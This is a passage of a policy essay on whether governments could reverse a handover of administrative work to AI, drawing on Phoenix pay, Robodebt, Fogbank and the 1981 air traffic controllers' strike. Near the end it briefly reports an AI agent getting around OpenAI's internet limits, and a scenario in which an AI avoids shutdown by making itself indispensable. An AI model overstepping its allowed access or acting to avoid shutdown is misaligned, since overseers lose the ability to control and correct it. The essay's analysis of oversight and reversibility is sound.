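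The AI Act is stronger on competence and authority, on paper. But the 2026 amendment relaxed a more general duty on AI literacy, so organisations that previously had to ensure their staff understood AI sufficiently now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The separate training requirement for overseers of high-risk systems remains. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, argues that an overseer lacks real authority if her manager reviews every override as an exception. The same would be true of an official whose performance targets reward speed.

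France has tried to secure human control at an earlier point. Its 2023 law for the Paris Olympics allowed software to analyse surveillance footage at large events. *Artificial Public Administration* (Pomahač, 2024) recounts that the Constitutional Council accepted this in principle because people would permanently control the software's development and use. This kind of control does not depend on a person checking each result in 72 seconds. It also does not give individuals a decision made by a person, although the French software was not supposed to make decisions about them.

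### Oversight as an excuse

Green mainly objects that rules on human oversight can do harm even when agencies obey them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world and concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms. A government can adopt an otherwise unacceptable system by promising that an official will catch its mistakes, and the agency and the supplier can blame the official when she misses one.

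The Dutch experiments do not fully support his first conclusion, because civil servants deferred to the algorithm no more than to an expert. His second conclusion needs only that oversight catch fewer mistakes than the agency claimed when it adopted the system. Neither European law requires anyone to measure this before the system goes into use.

Green proposed replacing individual oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using any algorithm for the decision and show evidence that the planned human review works. The public or its representatives would have to approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. This process might keep agencies from adopting tools that are too unreliable to use without constant correction.

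Such approval could fail, as it did when the Australian Cabinet approved Robodebt and Dutch legislators passed the harsh repayment rules. Approval by elected politicians adds little if they depend on the agency for information or want the savings as much as it does.

The demand for evidence is the more useful half of Green's proposal, and an agency could meet it cheaply. Before relying on its reviewers, it could mix 100 decisions it knows are wrong into several thousand ordinary ones, without telling the reviewers which are which. If they caught 90, the agency would have some basis for its promise that a person decides. If they caught 15, it would have to give them more time, change the system or stop using it for those decisions. Repeating the test after each major update would show whether oversight was getting worse as the software improved.

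## Whether a handover could be undone

An agency that finds its reviewers are missing most of the software's mistakes can stop using the software only if people can take over the work. Stopping was simple in the Australian and Dutch benefits scandals, because the agencies only had to end their demands for money. Claim 4, however, concerns systems that a state relies on every day. Two arguments support it. One is that advanced AI could keep institutions unchanged for millions of years. The other relies only on ordinary obstacles, such as a shortage of trained officials, making it too slow or too expensive to go back.

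### Institutions that last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that people could use advanced AI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They assumed AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They claimed only that this would be feasible and said little about how likely it is.

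Past regimes ended for several reasons. Foreign armies defeated some, as happened to Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Leaders died, and their successors wanted something else. New technology sometimes favoured new values, and soldiers sometimes joined a coup or let it happen. Advanced AI might remove all of these causes.

A handover could last only if the institution's goals survived. A written constitution records little of what its drafters thought, so later generations have to guess how it applies to new problems. An AI could store its makers' views in far more detail, and officials could start up a copy of the original AI whenever a hard case arose. Digital error correction would protect the copies from decay. Suppose each copy of the data has a 1% chance of corruption between checks. A majority vote among three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among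 five copies about 0.001%. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far apart.

An AI that keeps learning might still change its goals, even with perfect storage. The institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested version, have fresh copies check experienced ones, and put important decisions to a vote among copies with different histories. If the copies kept disagreeing about a question, the institution could forbid the question. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

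Rulers now depend on officials and soldiers to enforce their orders, and these people can refuse. An institution staffed by loyal AI would have no human defectors, and it could also watch everyone else. In 2022, computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year, several times the world's average output per person. Finnveden and colleagues expected the price to fall a long way and thought much lighter surveillance would probably be enough.

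The argument depends on three assumptions. First, people must learn to give AI the goals they intend, which the authors considered less certain than preserving data. They thought solving a fairly easy version of this problem would be enough, since human-level AI is sufficient and an institution without rivals can run slow, expensive tests. Second, the institution must have uncontested military and economic power, so the competition between developers that makes long training pauses difficult would also hinder lock-in. Third, someone with that power must want the institution to be permanent. The authors accepted that almost nobody might choose to build an institution they could not later change.

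Removing a single cause of instability may not keep a government in power much longer. In an analysis by Anders Sandberg, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing were eliminated. But a government would not need every safeguard at the start, because it could make itself stable for a few decades and use that time to extend its hold. Opponents might then have no obvious moment to object.

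Lock-in could also leave people in control. An institution could resist every change except those voters decide on, which would make democracy permanent. Claim 4 therefore also needs the premise that the arrangement shuts people out.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, earlier relied on lock-in to argue that this century could be the most important in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but nobody can yet test its engineering argument. Claim 4 can be true with far less than lock-in, because if going back took fifteen years, most governments would lose power before they finished.

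### Lost staff and skill

Canada's federal payroll shows how quickly a state can lose experienced staff. In 2009 the government began to replace a 40-year-old pay system. It abolished about 1,200 positions for pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors, and created 460 at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. New software called Phoenix, launched in 2016, was supposed to make up for the smaller staff and help save C$70 million a year.

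Many of the experienced pay advisers did not move to Miramichi. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), each adviser handled an average of 184 employees' files before centralisation. The government expected this to rise to 200 after centralisation and 400 with Phoenix. By July 2015 the new advisers were managing about 150, which the auditors attributed largely to a lack of training and experience. Because the experienced advisers were lost before the software was introduced, Phoenix is evidence about losing staff rather than about automation as such. In April 2016, soon after the launch, 30% of employees had errors in a single paycheque, and a year later about 51% did.

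Staff can also lose their skills while keeping their jobs. Nineteen doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They had found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before then, but afterwards they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

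The change is striking because it appeared within about three months. But the study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them may have contributed. It also involved only one AI system, as The Decoder noted. The study did not test whether the doctors would recover their skill after a few months without AI, which is the more important question for claim 4.

An organisation may lose a skill entirely and still get it back. American nuclear laboratories made a secret warhead material, codenamed Fogbank, in the 1980s. When they needed it again, they had few records, and almost all the experts had retired or left, according to Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*. Solving the production problems cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, according to the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress.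 The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blamed poor management and disputed that expertise was lacking, but on either account the laboratories regained the ability to make Fogbank.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason why a government might not pay to rebuild lost expertise. Once expertise falls below a critical level, rebuilding it competes for money with AI that already does the job, so a rational institution would not rebuild it. Fogbank fits this reasoning, because the laboratories that recovered the process had no machine that could make the material without them. A tax office with working AI would find it much harder to justify the expense.

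### Dependence on suppliers

Phoenix ran on PeopleSoft, a commercial package that IBM had customised for the government. Oracle, which owned PeopleSoft, was due to stop supporting that version in 2018, two years after Phoenix launched, and the department responsible for Phoenix had not planned an upgrade. The department secured a one-year extension, without which it would have had to maintain the software itself.

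In May 2025 Canada chose another commercial product, Dayforce, to replace Phoenix. Three months later the American private equity firm Thoma Bravo announced it was buying the supplier. The contract remains valid and requires the supplier to keep all data in Canada, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). That requirement protects the records, but officials couldn't run the payroll with the records alone if the supplier withdrew the product. The preliminary cost estimate for the new system is above C$4.2 billion and excludes important costs of moving departments to it, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system*.

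Canada is exchanging one supplier for another, but governments sometimes take outsourced work back. In England and Wales, private companies supervised low- and medium-risk offenders from 2015 until 2021, when the government took over the work again. Many of the companies' probation officers moved to the public service and brought their skills with them. A state that ended a contract for AI caseworkers would have no such people to take on.

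### Work that people can no longer keep up with

An administration can come to depend on automation even when people still do most of the work. In the twelve months to 25 March 2026, the Canadian pay centre received about 1.37 million transactions. Its staff processed 1.14 million by hand and automation handled another 346,000, according to figures from Public Services and Procurement Canada. Without automation, the number of transactions waiting would have grown by about 234,000 instead of falling.

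The centre could feasibly close that gap with about a fifth more manual work. But if software handled 95% of an agency's cases, doing them all by hand would take twenty times as many caseworkers. The number of cases may also rise, because people will probably apply more often if they can do it in a minute through an AI assistant, and software can draft their appeals.

Legislators can also write more complicated rules if software applies them. Canada had meant to simplify its pay rules before introducing Dayforce, but progress was slow, so the government is adding extensions that can process the old rules. The extensions will cost at least C$4 million a year. But a parliament that replaced twenty conditions for a benefit with three would reduce the number of officials needed to run the benefit without the software.

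### People and systems that resist

Even a temporary arrangement creates people who gain from it. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government limited the number of flights, which kept new low-cost airlines out of the market. Dollars & Sense's *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike* pointed out that established airlines would get relief from competition for the two years the authorities expected rebuilding to take. After a handover to AI, the supplier would want to keep its contract, ministers would already have spent the savings, and applicants would be used to getting permits within minutes.

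People who benefit from a system may also control the evidence about it. The managers of the Phoenix project were the only source of information about it for the department's most senior official, and they did not tell him about important problems just before the launch. Officials who concealed the flaws in Robodebt had similar control over information.

There is much less evidence of effective resistance by AI itself. The agent that got around OpenAI's internet limits in September 2026 did not stop staff from ending its run. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 avoids a shutdown mainly by making itself indispensable to officials. A system with no aims of its own could also become indispensable by being useful. Obedient AI may also make a handover hard to undo. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could let leaders make commitments that nobody can revoke. For example, if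 a president ordered loyal AI systems never to return decisions to officials, the systems could obstruct her successor by following that order.

### How long rebuilding would take

Suppose an agency needs 1,000 officers to do its work without AI and has 150 left. Each can train one new officer every two years, and new officers can then train others. The number doubles every two years and reaches 1,200 after six, enough for full staffing. If automation has meanwhile allowed the workload to grow tenfold, the agency needs 10,000 officers. It has 9,600 after twelve years and passes its target after fourteen.

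The result depends heavily on how many officers the agency kept.

| Officers kept | Years until 1,000 | Years until 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 18 |
| 75 | 8 | 16 |
| 150 | 6 | 14 |
| 300 | 4 | 12 |
| 600 | 2 | 10 |

Doubling the reserve shortens recovery by two years in most of these cases. A reserve of fixed size becomes less useful as the workload grows. To keep the recovery time at six years after a tenfold increase in workload, the agency would need a reserve of 1,250, which is more than its original staff.

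The example is optimistic in assuming that officers can train others without neglecting their own cases, that enough people apply, and that nobody leaves. If a tenth of the officers left every year, the staff would grow by about 62% every two years instead of doubling. It would then take eight years to reach 1,000 officers and eighteen years to reach 10,000.

In the 1981 US air traffic controllers' strike, about 11,400 of 17,272 controllers walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, a special investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The government dismissed those who did not return. By the rule in the example, the remaining controllers could have restored the original number within four years, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected to need two. An FAA official later told Congress that the workforce was fully staffed again by 1992, after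 almost 28,000 people had entered screening, according to the aviation blog Jetwhine (2026).

Training was one reason for the delay. In *Rehiring of Air Controllers*, a letter published in the Los Angeles Times, dismissed controllers wrote that recruits at the busiest sites usually needed three to five years to qualify fully. They wanted their jobs back, so they had an interest in stressing this. Many experienced controllers who had stayed also retired or became managers. But thousands of trained people were available the whole time, and the government's choice not to take most of them back accounts for part of the eleven years.

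### Reasons to expect a faster return

The strike also supports the best objection to claim 4, that states cope surprisingly well in emergencies. Within weeks, the system could handle 75% to 83% of scheduled airline traffic with about a third of its controllers. It did this by cutting flights, by as much as half at major airports during peak hours. For more than a decade, the FAA also hired retired staff where shortages were critical, according to *Air Traffic Controller Strike*.

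A benefits agency could ration its work in the same way, by extending existing awards without review and having officials decide only urgent claims. If 300 officers were enough for those, the agency in the example would have humans deciding the most important claims again after two years instead of six. But the controllers who kept working were already qualified and had practised until the day before. Officials who had spent ten years approving an AI's recommendations might be much less useful in a crisis.

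AI could also help people take the work back. If an AI tutor halved the training time, the six years in the example would become three and the fourteen would become seven. The software could keep deciding cases while people trained, and offices could take over from it one at a time. Canada already uses AI and other automation to help clear its pay backlog. The backlog has fallen by 65% since 2018, though the government also hired and trained more advisers. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* listed a plan to build automation for 160,000 cases as 9% complete when the target for clearing old cases was 72% complete.

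The AI can help train people to take the work back only if the government still trusts it. A state that wanted people back because they were easier to hold accountable could safely use the AI to train them, but a state that suspected the AI of hiding its mistakes would need an older system, an independent supplier or human teachers. The Polish results suggest that trainees should also practise without the AI, since help during training might leave them dependent on it.

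A third objection is that people often call a change irreversible without saying how long it would last or how much it would cost to reverse. *What is lock-in* quotes a definition that requires a state of affairs to persist for "a very large amount of time", which could mean a century or a billion years. Phoenix shows why these figures matter. According to *Ten years after Phoenix*, published by PIPSC, a union that represents federal employees, the government has spent nearly C$5 billion on the system's failures since 2017. That equals about seventy years of the expected savings. If the current schedule holds, the last departments will leave Phoenix around 2031, fifteen years after its launch. The decision was reversible at that cost only because the country could keep paying people, however badly, in the meantime.

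A useful version of claim 4 would therefore state who could reverse the change, how long the reversal would take and what it would cost. In a country that votes every four years, a fourteen-year plan has to last through at least three elections. Each new government could save money by cancelling the plan, while the benefits of keeping it would go mostly to a later government.

### Signs that reversal is becoming harder

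Governments can use the staffing calculation to track how many years an agency would need before it could do its work without AI. To calculate this, the agency would have to know how many officers can decide a case unaided, how long it takes to train another, and how large the current workload is. Counting officers by job title would be unreliable, because an officer who has only ever approved recommendations may not be able to decide a case from the original documents. Regular tests without the software would show whether skills were declining and give staff practice in working unaided, which experts have recommended for doctors.

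Another warning is that many pay centre workers have temporary contracts. Canada extended the contracts of 750 to 800 of them only until the end of December 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts*. CFJC Today's *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch* reports that the government is also cutting about 40,000 public service jobs from a peak of 368,000. Each departure creates extra work for the pay centre, and a spokesperson would not say whether the cuts would affect the centre's own staff.

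The margin between a system's planned replacement and the end of support for it is a useful measure of dependence on the supplier. Support for Phoenix could end as early as 2036. Canada planned to complete the replacement by 2034, then brought the date forward by about three years, which widened the margin from two years to about five. If support ends before the replacement is complete, the government will have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers or maintain the software itself.

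Agencies should also record when they last managed without the system. Canada's federal payroll system, Phoenix, had a contingency plan, but the department finished it less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. All but one of the plan's scenarios assumed that Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem. A benefits agency could switch off its AI in one office for a week every year and measure how long the staff took to clear the backlog. If that took two weeks in the first year and six in the third, with the same number of claims, the office would be losing its ability to work without the AI.
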